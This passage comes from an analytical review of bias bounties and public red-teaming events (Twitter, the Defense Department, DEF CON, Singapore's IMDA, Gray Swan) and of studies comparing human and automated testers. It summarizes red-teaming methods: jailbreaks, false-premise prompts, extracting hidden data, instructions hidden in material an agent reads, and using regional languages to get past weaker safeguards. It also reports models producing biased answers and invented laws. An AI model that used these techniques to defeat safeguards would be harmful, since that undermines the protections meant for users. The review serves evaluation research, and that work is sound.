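Organizers of the Twitter contest later founded a nonprofit called Bias Buccaneers. According to OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, its stated aim was to find and fix ethical problems "in the algorithms all companies use". In its late 2022 contest, participants received 15,000 computer-generated faces, only some of them labeled, and built a model to label the rest by skin tone, perceived gender and age group. The score combined accuracy, the gap in accuracy between groups, the handling of noisy images and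 the efficiency of the code. Prizes came to $16,000. A good model of this kind could help auditors who have photographs but no demographic information about the people in them, but the contest did not examine any company's algorithm for bias. Kucenko and colleagues could not find out who had won, and the nonprofit's website was down when they looked.

The US Department of Defense ran another test in January 2024, with help from the bounty platform Bugcrowd and a company called ConductorAI. Participants tested an open-source language model that they could reach only through a chat window. They had to invent plausible military uses in which the model favored or disadvantaged a group that US law protects. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings reached the final round. The prize pool was $24,000, with $9,000 for the winner and $250 for people who got through the qualifying round.

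Keith Hoodlet, the security professional who won the contest, reports in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* (2024) that he submitted 150 findings. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and often assumed that senior officers were men. When asked which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly chose those whose chief executives were men with English names. It favored young men for a medical research project even when instructed to choose a diverse group.

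In some of Hoodlet's tests, the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. He put the odds of this by chance at under 0.06%, but they are about one in a billion if every set of three is equally likely each time. The repetition proves only that the model is consistent, because a fair model would also keep choosing the same three people if they were the best qualified. Showing bias requires paired prompts, as with the career adviser, and Hoodlet says he ended up using a similar method.

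Hoodlet found the judging maddening. Checkers rejected some findings because the model had hedged, for example by calling women "likely" to be caretakers at home. They reproduced others, then told him that the client saw no bias, without saying why. Perhaps a dozen findings lost their valid status after he asked for their priority to be corrected. He had money at stake, and this is only his account, but his complaint about hedging is convincing, because an officer who reads that women are likely to stay at home may act on it even if the model sounds unsure. He also credits the organizers for trying something without an agreed list of biases or a clear test for them.

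The head of the Defense Department's AI office said the results "could powerfully impact future DOD AI policies and adoption", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The department announced two contests, but Kucenko and colleagues found no trace of the second.

Bugcrowd began selling private bias assessments the same year. The customer decides how long the search lasts, what it covers, how to score severity and how to pay. Bugcrowd brings in researchers it trusts who are skilled at writing prompts. Its founder, Casey Ellis, told Communications of the ACM about earlier private work on bias for financial, retail and social media companies. There may have been more bias bounties than are publicly known, but outsiders can learn little from findings that stay with the customer.

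### Humane Intelligence's series

Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs red-teaming events. In 2024 it announced that it would run ten bias bounties over the next year, with support from Google.org. Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty* lists four sets of challenges between May 2024 and November 2025, each with several levels or tracks. A fifth set followed on Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries.

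| Opened | Task |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Write prompts, generate data or build predictors to expose biased, false or misleading answers from language models |
| September 2024 | Train a model to recognize disguised extremist propaganda in images, with the counterterrorism company Revontulet |
| November 2024 | Recommend sites for planting trees, or write about fairness in such recommendations, with the Indian Forest Service |
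| October 2025 | Improve video meetings for neurodivergent people, with Valence AI and CoNA Lab |
| August 2026 | Measure whether open maps neglect the US communities most exposed to heat, wildfire and drought, with Radiant Earth |

Each of the first three sets offered about $10,000 in prizes. In the first, beginners could win $800 for finding gaps in a dataset and writing prompts that drew harmful answers, and the advanced prizes of $1,500 were for building a model to predict which prompts would draw them. The later sets mostly asked participants to build or design something. That may produce useful tools, but someone who has only noticed that a product treats them badly would have little to submit.

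Humane Intelligence hoped that moving to Zindi would cut costs, standardize the scoring and attract people without advanced degrees. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) uses standardized scoring. Participants compare an open map with other public records and estimate how much the map is missing in each census tract. Their rank depends on how closely their estimates match figures that the organizers have already calculated. Software also scores each entry on five measures of fairness, but those scores don't affect the ranking. Of the $10,000 prize pool, $500 goes to the best discovery that the software missed.

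Automatic scoring means the judges don't have to spend a weekend scoring entries by hand, as Twitter's team did, and a limit of ten submissions a day keeps any one team from filling the queue. But automatic scoring works because the organizers chose in advance which bias to look for. They suspect that the communities most at risk are also the worst mapped, and nearly all the prize money rewards accurate measurement of that bias.

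### Who wins, and which companies take part

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programs: Twitter's, Bias Buccaneers', the Defense Department's, Bugcrowd's and Humane Intelligence's. All five were time-limited contests run by US organizations, though the search covered only material in English. They counted only programs that paid outsiders, and did not include the "Bias-a-thon" of November 2023, in which Penn State students and faculty looked for prompts that exposed bias in popular AI tools (Penn State, *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools*).

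Most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even though four of the five programs were open to the public. Nobody has published the backgrounds of losing entrants, so it is unclear whether nontechnical people entered and did badly or never entered at all. Twitter did report successful entries from people without expertise in machine learning. At Humane Intelligence, six winning people and teams appear in more than one set, which suggests a loyal but perhaps not very large group of participants.

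Forrester had predicted that several major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool, and no public contest since then has clearly changed that. The nearest case is Humane Intelligence's 2025 contest on video meetings. Zoom's *Humane Intelligence* says that the company gave a small grant to support the winners, but Humane Intelligence ran the contest, which covered meeting platforms in general. Humane Intelligence has also announced plans, without a set date, for a round with the organization Digital Green on FarmerChat, an AI assistant for small farmers.

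Companies pay outsiders well to find other flaws in AI. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its safeguards on biology, seven times Twitter's total prize fund. With bias, companies fear regulators and bad publicity, the Forrester analyst told Communications of the ACM. After Twitter's contest, an NBC News headline called its algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. Smaller companies have further reasons to wait. In Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*, the head of a firm that lends to people with lawsuits said a bounty would be premature while the firm was still improving its data.

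Regulation can also encourage companies to invite scrutiny. In 2021 Zelros, which sells AI to insurers, entered a contest organized by French financial regulators to try to show that its algorithms were unbiased. Its customers must choose technology that complies with the rules, so a good result could help it win business, whereas Twitter had no comparable reason to invite scrutiny.

### Objections and replies

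AlgorithmWatch complained that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant tool, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the software that ranks posts or matches users with advertisements would have mattered more. Kenway and colleagues added that Twitter risked little, since the complaints, the internal study and the code were all public already. The low stakes arguably made the contest possible, because Twitter's staff had worried about trade secrets and it helped that the code was already open. That was a good argument for a first experiment in 2021, but it is weaker now that five years have passed without a company opening anything more important.

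The pay drew criticism too. AlgorithmWatch put the $7,000 at about two weeks of a software engineer's wages, though Clarke said the work would have taken her team a year. About 25 entrants received nothing, and neither did the users who had first raised the problem. Chowdhury answered that people had always done this work for free, and a contest at least pays some of them. The Defense Department's $250 payments reached more people, but only those who had already produced five valid findings. A fixed fee for every competent test would be fairer and would also pay for tests that find nothing, but the organizer would have to decide who counts as competent.

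In a 2023 article summarized by Kucenko and colleagues, Paola Lopez argued that Twitter could claim to be transparent while revealing little. Entrants could feed in pictures and see the scores and crops, but not why the model scored one face higher than another. Lopez also thought the contest strengthened Twitter's position in the argument about its bias. Both points seem fair, although outsiders can prove that a model is biased toward lighter skin without knowing why.

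The hardest objection to answer is that organizers judge themselves. Twitter's staff graded the entries before the judges saw them, the Defense Department's side could rule that a finding showed no bias even after it was reproduced, and Bugcrowd's customers write their own severity scales. Outside judges help somewhat, but the right to publish probably helps more, because a finder whose report the company rejects can then make the evidence public. Twitter and Bias Buccaneers both allowed participants to publish after a set time. Kucenko and colleagues could not determine the publication rules for the other three programs.

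### The case for community ownership

Members of Queer in AI, an organization of queer AI researchers, examined the conflict of interest further in a workshop on bias bounties. They published the results in 2023 as *Bound by the Bounty*. Nathaniel Dennler, the paper's first author, also co-wrote the survey by Kucenko and colleagues, which sets out the workshop's conclusions.

Participants worried that companies would neglect queer users because there are few of them, and that taking part could harm the people who did. A person who reports that a system mistreats gay men may have to reveal that he is gay, and testers may have to read a lot of abuse. Participants also doubted that a company's form could capture how the meaning of a word changes with who says it and where. They pointed out, too, that bounties rest on the assumption that the system should exist. For example, a contest to make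 software guess people's gender more accurately has no place for the objection that software should not guess gender at all.

The paper concludes that bounties cannot be effective unless the communities concerned own them. Queer people would then decide what counts as harm and how serious it is, instead of the company judging its own system. The paper also finds some value in ordinary bounties, because they at least take the search for bias out of the company's hands.

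I find this argument convincing about who should judge, but owning the contest does not give a community group the power to fix the product. The group can test a public chatbot and publish what it finds, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to examine or change the model, and somebody has to fund the prizes. The paper acknowledges part of this problem and calls for outside incentives to make companies act. Kucenko and colleagues suggest the smaller step of having companies and users design a bounty together, though they admit that companies may see even that as a burden. Nobody appears to have compared a community-run bounty with a company-run one, so the case for community ownership rests on the participants' experience and on the argument itself.

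### From a winning entry to a rate of harm

A contest is a good way to show that a flaw exists. Kulynych told TNW (2021) that he had not had enough time to be rigorous and that his entry had many limitations. He thought this was good, because an entry that only hints at a harm can still reveal it early.

Because entrants work in haste and compete for prizes, contests are also a poor guide to how common a flaw is. Kulynych searched for changes that would raise a face's score, and Verő compared the richest quarter of homes with the poorest. Both methods were sensible ways to find a bias, but neither measures how many ordinary photographs Twitter cropped unfairly. Estimating that would require a random sample of real posts.

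Organizers could make more use of duplicate reports, for example to estimate how many biases remain unfound. Suppose two teams work independently, one finds 12 biases, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the biases that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the biases, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. The estimate will be too low if the teams have similar backgrounds and look in the same places, as the winners' lists suggest they might. Twitter mentioned that several entries had reported similar harms, but its account did not say how many.

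Whether a contest reduces harm depends on what happens after the prizes are awarded. Twitter was already abandoning its cropping tool, so even if unfair crops disappeared completely, that would be little evidence that the contest helped. The Defense Department could learn more by rerunning the prompts from Hoodlet's 150 reports on any language model it now plans to use and publishing how many of the biases remain.

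## Public red-teaming events and what they found

Public red-teaming events involve far more people than the bias contests did, but bias is usually only one of the things they test for. Most participants spend a few hours with models they did not choose and submit the conversations in which they think a model went wrong. Human graders or software then decide whether it did.

### DEF CON 2023

The largest event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacker conference where Twitter had held its contest two years earlier. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organized it with support from the White House. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) presented it as the first public event of its kind. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants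 Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

Participants chose from 21 challenges, which involved making a model do something specific, such as reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a US law. They submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The top three participants each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

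Three challenges dealt directly with unequal treatment of groups. In one, participants had to get a model to state that some group was less "valuable" than others. In another, they had to get it to make a false statement based on a demographic assumption, for example that Elon Musk must be Black because he comes from Africa. In the "overcorrection" challenge, they had to show that a model answered similar questions differently for a minority and a majority. These three made up 14% of the challenges but just under 10% of the conversations, with 1,684 in total compared with 2,350 for the credit card number challenge alone.

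In 2024 the organizers published a transparency report, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates from it. (The article treats 2,702 as the number of submissions, but in the slides it is the number accepted.)

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
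| False statements about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| Calling a group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These rates measure how often graders accepted participants' submissions, not how often the chatbots gave bad answers. The 24% figure means that graders rejected about three quarters of the conversations in which participants thought they had succeeded. It leaves out any participant who tried ten times to make a model insult a group, failed and submitted nothing. Some of the rejected conversations may have contained milder bias, because the rules required an open statement that one group is worth less, which excluded cases like the career adviser that encourages fewer women than men to negotiate.

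The overcorrection challenge most resembled the paired-prompt tests that reveal this kind of bias. Graders accepted its submissions more often than those claiming open contempt, which suggests that unequal treatment was easier to demonstrate. But the evidence is limited because this challenge drew the fewest conversations of all 21.

Participants had the most success when they asked about something untrue as if it were a fact. When told that Qatar was the world's biggest iron producer, one chatbot described the country's ore reserves. According to the transparency report's executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), this means people may get biased answers without trying to, because they often mention their opinions and circumstances when they talk to a chatbot. The models mostly matched the tone of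 hostile questions without escalating, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

### Singapore 2024

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran an event entirely about bias with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds. In November, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online. Participants tested versions of Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages. Each country received three of the four models under code names.

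Before the event, the experts voted on the kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own countries. Gender, region and social class came up often. Experts from India also chose caste, those from South Korea chose physical appearance, and those from Vietnam chose bias against young people, since Vietnamese culture gives older people more respect. Most earlier tests of bias came from the United States, so they covered few of these concerns.

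The testers had to write as ordinary users, in English for one challenge and in their own language for the other. They flagged any answer they considered biased and explained why. Each success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two prompts and one point if it took three, with bonuses for variety. IMDA wanted short exchanges because it planned to turn the results into an automated test.

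Annotators then marked each flagged answer as harmful or not in a shared spreadsheet, and someone else reviewed their work. Each country had one annotator who knew its language, while staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers. Annotators had trained for half a day, partly on borderline cases where a stereotype overlaps with a fact. The table covers the November round, and each rate is the share of flagged answers that annotators accepted.

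| Type of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% of 218 | 69.6% of 352 |
| Region or nationality | 48.9% of 180 | 64.8% of 330 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% of 207 | 63.8% of 298 |
| Social class | 46.2% of 145 | 66.2% of 281 |
| Concerns specific to one country | 44.3% of 79 | 77.3% of 119 |
| All types | 49.2% of 829 | 67.2% of 1,380 |

The December round produced 3,104 flagged answers, and annotators accepted 61% of them, almost the same share as in November.

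The 55.6% for race, religion and ethnicity is a share of flagged answers only, although IMDA describes it as a share of "all prompts". If a tester read 100 answers and flagged ten, and the annotator accepted six, the table would show a success rate of 60%, even though both people recognized bias in only 6% of the answers.

The higher rate in regional languages may have several causes. IMDA attributes it to developers' safeguards working less well outside English, a weakness it found in every language except Mandarin and Hindi. But the annotators also differed, and if the IMDA staff were stricter than the national annotators, the same gap would appear even if the models were equally biased in English and the regional languages. The testers could also express themselves better in their own languages, and the instructions let them reuse prompts from the English challenge. IMDA acknowledges the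 difference in fluency and calls its results indicative.

The second challenge could have produced better evidence, because testers could enter a prompt in both languages on a split screen. Counting the prompts that produced bias in only one language, with the same bilingual person judging both answers, would have removed much of the uncertainty. Country-specific concerns still had the lowest success rate in English and the highest in regional languages, which suggests that developers may have mostly trained their models to avoid the stereotypes that Americans worry about.

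Individual examples also need careful interpretation. One tester asked for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, and the tester flagged these choices as racial stereotypes. A model that assigned one name from each group at random would produce this combination one time in six. Repeating the request 20 times would show whether the model favored it.

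IMDA also doubts some of its testers' prompts. A few forced the model to choose which of two groups commits more crime, and the model may have picked whichever group was named first. In another case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, and the tester objected that the model suggested only cities in Bihar. Many people there do look for a partner from their own region, so the advice was arguably good.

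Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Finding suitable annotators, training them and checking their work took a lot of resources. Annotators had difficulty choosing between "harmful" and "not harmful", especially in borderline cases, and those at the November event also struggled to finish in time. IMDA concluded that more than one person should judge each answer in a regional language, which would at least double the work.

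### DEF CON 2024 and the cost of judging

The second DEF CON event, in August 2024, asked participants for much stronger evidence. All 495 tested one model, OLMo, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to catch harmful requests. They had to show that the two together systematically contradicted their model card, a public document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. The organizers deliberately made claims in the card that no model could meet. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single report, gives the example of a claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

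A tester can check a claim like that, but one offensive answer isn't enough, because the card allows for one in 20. If the true refusal rate is 90%, the tester needs about 185 questions for an 80% chance of proving the shortfall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The questions must also be a fair sample of toxic questions, not just the ones most likely to draw an offensive answer.

McGregor and colleagues, several of whom sat on the judging panel, compare each of the 200 reports to a scientific paper in need of peer review. The judges asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. They began with quick checks, returned most reports to their writers after these checks, and read closely only the reports that passed.

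During the event, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. Participants responded by producing jailbreaks in bulk, so the judges had to stop paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer was annoyed by both the original standard and the later change, but he kept talking to the judges and learned to build a proper case. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the organizers paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend small rewards with a strict limit.

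The model card did not rule out legal advice, so the winner of the best-report prize asked OLMo to summarize laws that did not exist, and it usually did. He submitted eight prompts with a success rate for each. The judges liked the report but asked for 20 different prompts before they would pay the higher award, and he supplied them.

On the second day, the organizers also required submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading those in Japanese and Korean. This was understandable at a two-day event, but an English-only rule could exclude much of the bias that non-English speakers encounter. In Singapore, testers flagged far more answers in their own languages than in English.

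Judging may well have cost more than the prizes. If each of the 200 reports took one hour of a judge's time at $50 an hour, judging would have cost $10,000. That estimate leaves out the volunteers who helped participants improve their reports and the legal experts the judges consulted.

Some features of the event reduced the work. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks caught several reports whose conclusions did not match their data. McGregor and colleagues think the most useful addition would be a way for testers to label each answer themselves, for example as safe or unsafe, so that judges could check a sample. The automatic scoring tools they tried confused people more than they helped.

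McGregor and colleagues also propose filtering submissions by each person's track record, as Bugcrowd does for its paying customers. That would save a lot of time, but someone who reports a single bias in a product they use has no track record. They suspect they were able to judge every submission partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. A more varied crowd would find more kinds of harm, and judging them would require more kinds of expert.

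They advise companies to prohibit any use of a model for which the companies cannot assess reports. This makes sense for legal advice, which a model can decline to give, but it does not work for bias, which can appear in almost any use.

### Contests that software can judge

Security contests avoid most of this work by hiding a string of text, called a flag, inside the system. A tester succeeds by extracting the flag, which software can confirm immediately. Singapore adopted this format for its second event in January 2026, when more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make seven simulated applications leak protected data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) attributes the change of subject to the spread of such applications and does not mention the difficulty of annotation. But after the first event, IMDA had said that human testing and annotation were very resource-intensive and that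 it was looking for ways to automate them.

The new format produced clearer success rates because they cover every attempt, not just the ones testers flagged. IMDA sorted the attempts into four types. Three succeeded more often in regional languages than in English (59% against 48%, 53% against 22%, and 47% against 46%). The fourth, which relied on social and cultural cues, succeeded less often (26% against 38%). Overall, the safeguards were therefore weaker outside English, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the type of attempt.

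In IMDA's most striking example, a tester extracted the data at once in Khmer but needed more than an hour in English. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from one person testing one application and the published accounts differ. The *Challenge Report* states that the tester used the same generic prompt in both languages, whereas IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, describes a much more elaborate argument in English.

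HackerOne and Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, held a similar contest over ten days in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Of those 217, about 98% solved the easiest challenge and 34% solved the hardest. Nine challenges involved extracting data, two involved making an AI system misjudge something, such as the urgency of a support ticket, and none concerned bias.

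Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers and runs a public contest site called the Arena, offers the largest prizes. For an earlier contest on AI agents, it collected $171,800 in prize money from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Software did much of the judging, and the institute's staff reviewed appeals by hand. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. The contest covered only attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works.

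Bias contests have offered much smaller prize funds. Twitter, Bias Buccaneers and the Defense Department offered $47,000 in total, and four of Humane Intelligence's sets added about $40,000. The $300,000 contest alone offered more than three times that combined amount. The typical prize fund for bias has stayed near $10,000 since 2024, while Gray Swan's has grown.

Sponsors never spent much on bias in public, so the money that went to security was new rather than moved from bias. Some of the attention did move to security. Singapore changed the subject of its event, and at DEF CON 2024, where participants could report any kind of flaw, the vast majority of submissions concerned the filter for harmful content. AI agents that browse the web and act for their users have made security more urgent, so developers have good reason to pay for it. Flags also make security contests easy to judge, whereas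 a bias contest of the same size would need hundreds of hours of annotation and might produce results its sponsors dislike.

### Who took part

Organizers often say that public events bring in people whom companies overlook. Before DEF CON 2023, Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31* promised more than 3,000 people "from all walks of life". The turnout was 2,244, including 220 students from 18 states whom SeedAI had flown in. KQED interviewed one of the students, David Karnowski of Long Beach, California, who had come to DEF CON for the AI challenge. Many of these students would probably not have come without the free travel. But they made up only about a tenth of the participants, and the organizers' slides don't break down the rest by age, sex, race or occupation.

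*STAR* (2024), a study in which paid participants tested language models, shows that it is possible to publish a demographic breakdown of testers. It reports their ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability status. About 24% were Black and 13% Hispanic, though all the testers lived in the United States.

Open invitations tend to reach people who already know the field. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public contest to find harmful pictures made by image generators, in which 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. The organizers recruited mainly academics because they could offer only a place on a leaderboard and the chance to publish. For the second round, they worked directly with communities in Sub-Saharan Africa (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, 2024). Singapore's partner institutes likewise chose their testers country by country.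 Both efforts suggest that organizers who want testers from particular groups need to recruit them directly.

Technical difficulty further limits who can take part. The best tester on Gray Swan's original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that agents take more expertise to attack and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The new Arena therefore includes beginners' challenges and training certificates. The same trend would do more harm to bias testing, because the people who recognize a local stereotype are rarely experts on AI agents.

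### How realistic the tests were

At DEF CON 2023, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. The published conversations do not identify the company behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a biased answer came from a popular chatbot or a research model.

Singapore's 2024 event tried harder to be realistic by asking testers for everyday prompts. IMDA concluded that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. But the testers earned points for finding bias, and their guide included tips on overriding the models' content checks. In several successful prompts, testers demanded a one-word answer to questions such as which region has the prettiest people. Users do sometimes ask such questions, and a model that names a region has shown some bias, but it is unknown how often this happens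 in real conversations.

The same applies to IMDA's finding that 86% of the successes in November took only one prompt. Single prompts earned three times as many points as three-prompt exchanges, so testers had an incentive to use them.

### What the public learned and what developers fixed

Researchers can reuse the results of a public event. Humane Intelligence released the DEF CON 2023 conversations and built its first bias bounty on them, and *STAR* used them as one of its comparison datasets. Singapore's list of local stereotypes is also public, so any developer can test a model against it.

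There is much less evidence about what participants learn. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on interviews and earlier research, treats public awareness of how AI can fail as a main purpose of these events. That is a reasonable aim, and the security engineer at DEF CON 2024 clearly learned a lot in two days. To show that participants generally learn from these events, organizers would have to test their understanding before and after.

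The record is weakest on whether companies fixed the flaws. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) discusses the first DEF CON event and warns that finding problems is of little use unless someone has a plan and the resources to deal with them. Because the companies' names were removed, the public could not follow up on any particular flaw. Companies may have fixed flaws privately, but outsiders cannot connect a fix to the event.

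The 2024 DEF CON event has the best documentation, because the organizers published every change to OLMo's model card. One change, made after the reports on legal advice, was a statement that the model was not meant to give it. McGregor and colleagues expect this to greatly reduce the risk among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings had probably not read any model card, and OLMo still answered legal questions. While reviewing reports, the judges discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than intended. McGregor and colleagues wrote that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit from the reports, but they had not yet measured any improvement.

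Fredrikson, who sells this kind of testing, says developers have made their models substantially harder to break since the first Arena contest in 2024, when skilled testers could usually defeat even the best models within about a day. Developers were also working on security in many other ways during that time, but they keep paying for the contests, which suggests they find the results useful.

Nobody has published even this much on bias. Singapore was well placed to check for progress because its two rounds in 2024 had produced 3,222 confirmed examples of bias. IMDA could have given the same prompts to the developers' newer models and had the same annotators judge the answers, but the 2026 event tested different models for a different kind of flaw.

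## Experiments on who tests and how

Public red-teaming events vary too many things at once to show what caused their results. In Singapore, for example, annotators accepted more of the flagged answers in regional languages than in English, but the gap could have come from the models, the testers' fluency or the annotators themselves. An experiment varies one of these and keeps the others fixed. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2022, but most measure jailbreaks, and few compare different kinds of human testers.

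### Crowdworkers with open instructions

Later studies mostly tried to improve on an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers received sample topics but no definition of harm. At each turn of the conversation, they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Together they made 38,961 attempts.

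About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attempts. Some repeated one question with a few words changed, which made sense for people paid by the task. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the workers' data.

Reviewers then reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated how successful each attempt had been. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised this to 0.49. The experiment therefore had two problems: a small, fairly uniform group had done most of the searching, and reviewers often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded.

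### Matching testers and judges to the group

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study with 225 testers and 8,360 conversations, examined both. Software wrote each tester's instructions by combining a rule to break, a level of persistence, a kind of use and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the target group made half of the attempts and outsiders made the rest, but the members were not significantly better at drawing out harmful answers.

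Membership made more difference to judging. Judges from the target group decided the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For outsiders, the paper gives 30% in its text and 39% in its table. The 39% figure is probably closer to the truth, because the table also shows outsiders at 41% for each rule separately. Members were clearly more likely to see hate speech (50% against 41%), but the difference for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could easily be due to chance.

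Members more often marked down indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often marked down a model that did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A panel of outsiders would therefore miss some of the members' objections and raise others of its own.

When two judges disagreed widely, a third read both explanations and wrote a verdict. Agreement was still only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale similar to Anthropic's. Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counts as promoting them. An organizer can clarify the rules in advance, but that won't remove differences in how offensive people find the same material.

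Studies of AI-generated images show that people can disagree widely about whether an image is harmful. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), people rated an AI-generated picture for the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". South Asian men from two generations called it mostly harmless, while young Latina women and young Black men called it completely harmful. These ratings may not represent the groups as a whole. Only 25 people rated another picture in the same dataset, so a category as narrow as "young Black men" may contain one or two people.

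Not all disagreement among raters comes from identity. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examined the reasons annotators gave for their ratings of 1,000 images from Adversarial Nibbler and found that blur or distortion affected judgments of safety. Organizers can at least ask different questions separately, as *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) did when it asked raters how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it.

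Majority votes discard much of this information. If two of ten judges belong to the group concerned and both find an answer degrading, the other eight can always outvote them. Publishing the ratings by group would keep the objection visible and let readers decide how much weight to give it.

### People and automated testers

The best-known comparison of manual and automated testing comes from Dreadnode, a company that runs a site of security puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some puzzles that required creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times faster when they succeeded.

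Users chose their own method, so this was not an experiment, and those who can write a program to attack a chatbot are probably more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues started by labeling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up early counted against the manual method. None of the puzzles involved bias.

Other results favor human testers. A review reprinted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) summarizes a study that compared human testers with a collection of automated attacks on models with added defenses. Against one defense, the humans succeeded on 51.7% of the harmful requests, while the automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. Against two others, the rates were 75.4% versus 10.0% and 87.9% versus 68.3%. Humans were especially good at eliciting harassment and bullying, which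 is closer to bias than most of what these studies measure.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why neither kind of result is conclusive. Open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and software can make thousands of attempts for the price of one human attempt. A fairer contest would give both sides the same budget, including the wages of whoever writes the software.

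The more important question for bias is whether people and software find different things. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that automated testers search a list of harms thoroughly but cannot detect that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this to bank security in the early 1990s, when cryptographers were perfecting their mathematics but nearly all cash-machine fraud came from faulty installation and careless procedures.

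Gaikwad also ran a small test in which an open model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave five to eight in each case when software translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba or Tagalog. Software also judged the answers, and no native speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The test supports the claim that English lists miss failures, but not the claim that automation cannot find them, since software on a laptop found these in about two hours once a person had thought of adding languages. Gaikwad says the argument would be refuted if software restricted to an English list found local harms as often as local testers did. Nobody appears to have run that comparison.

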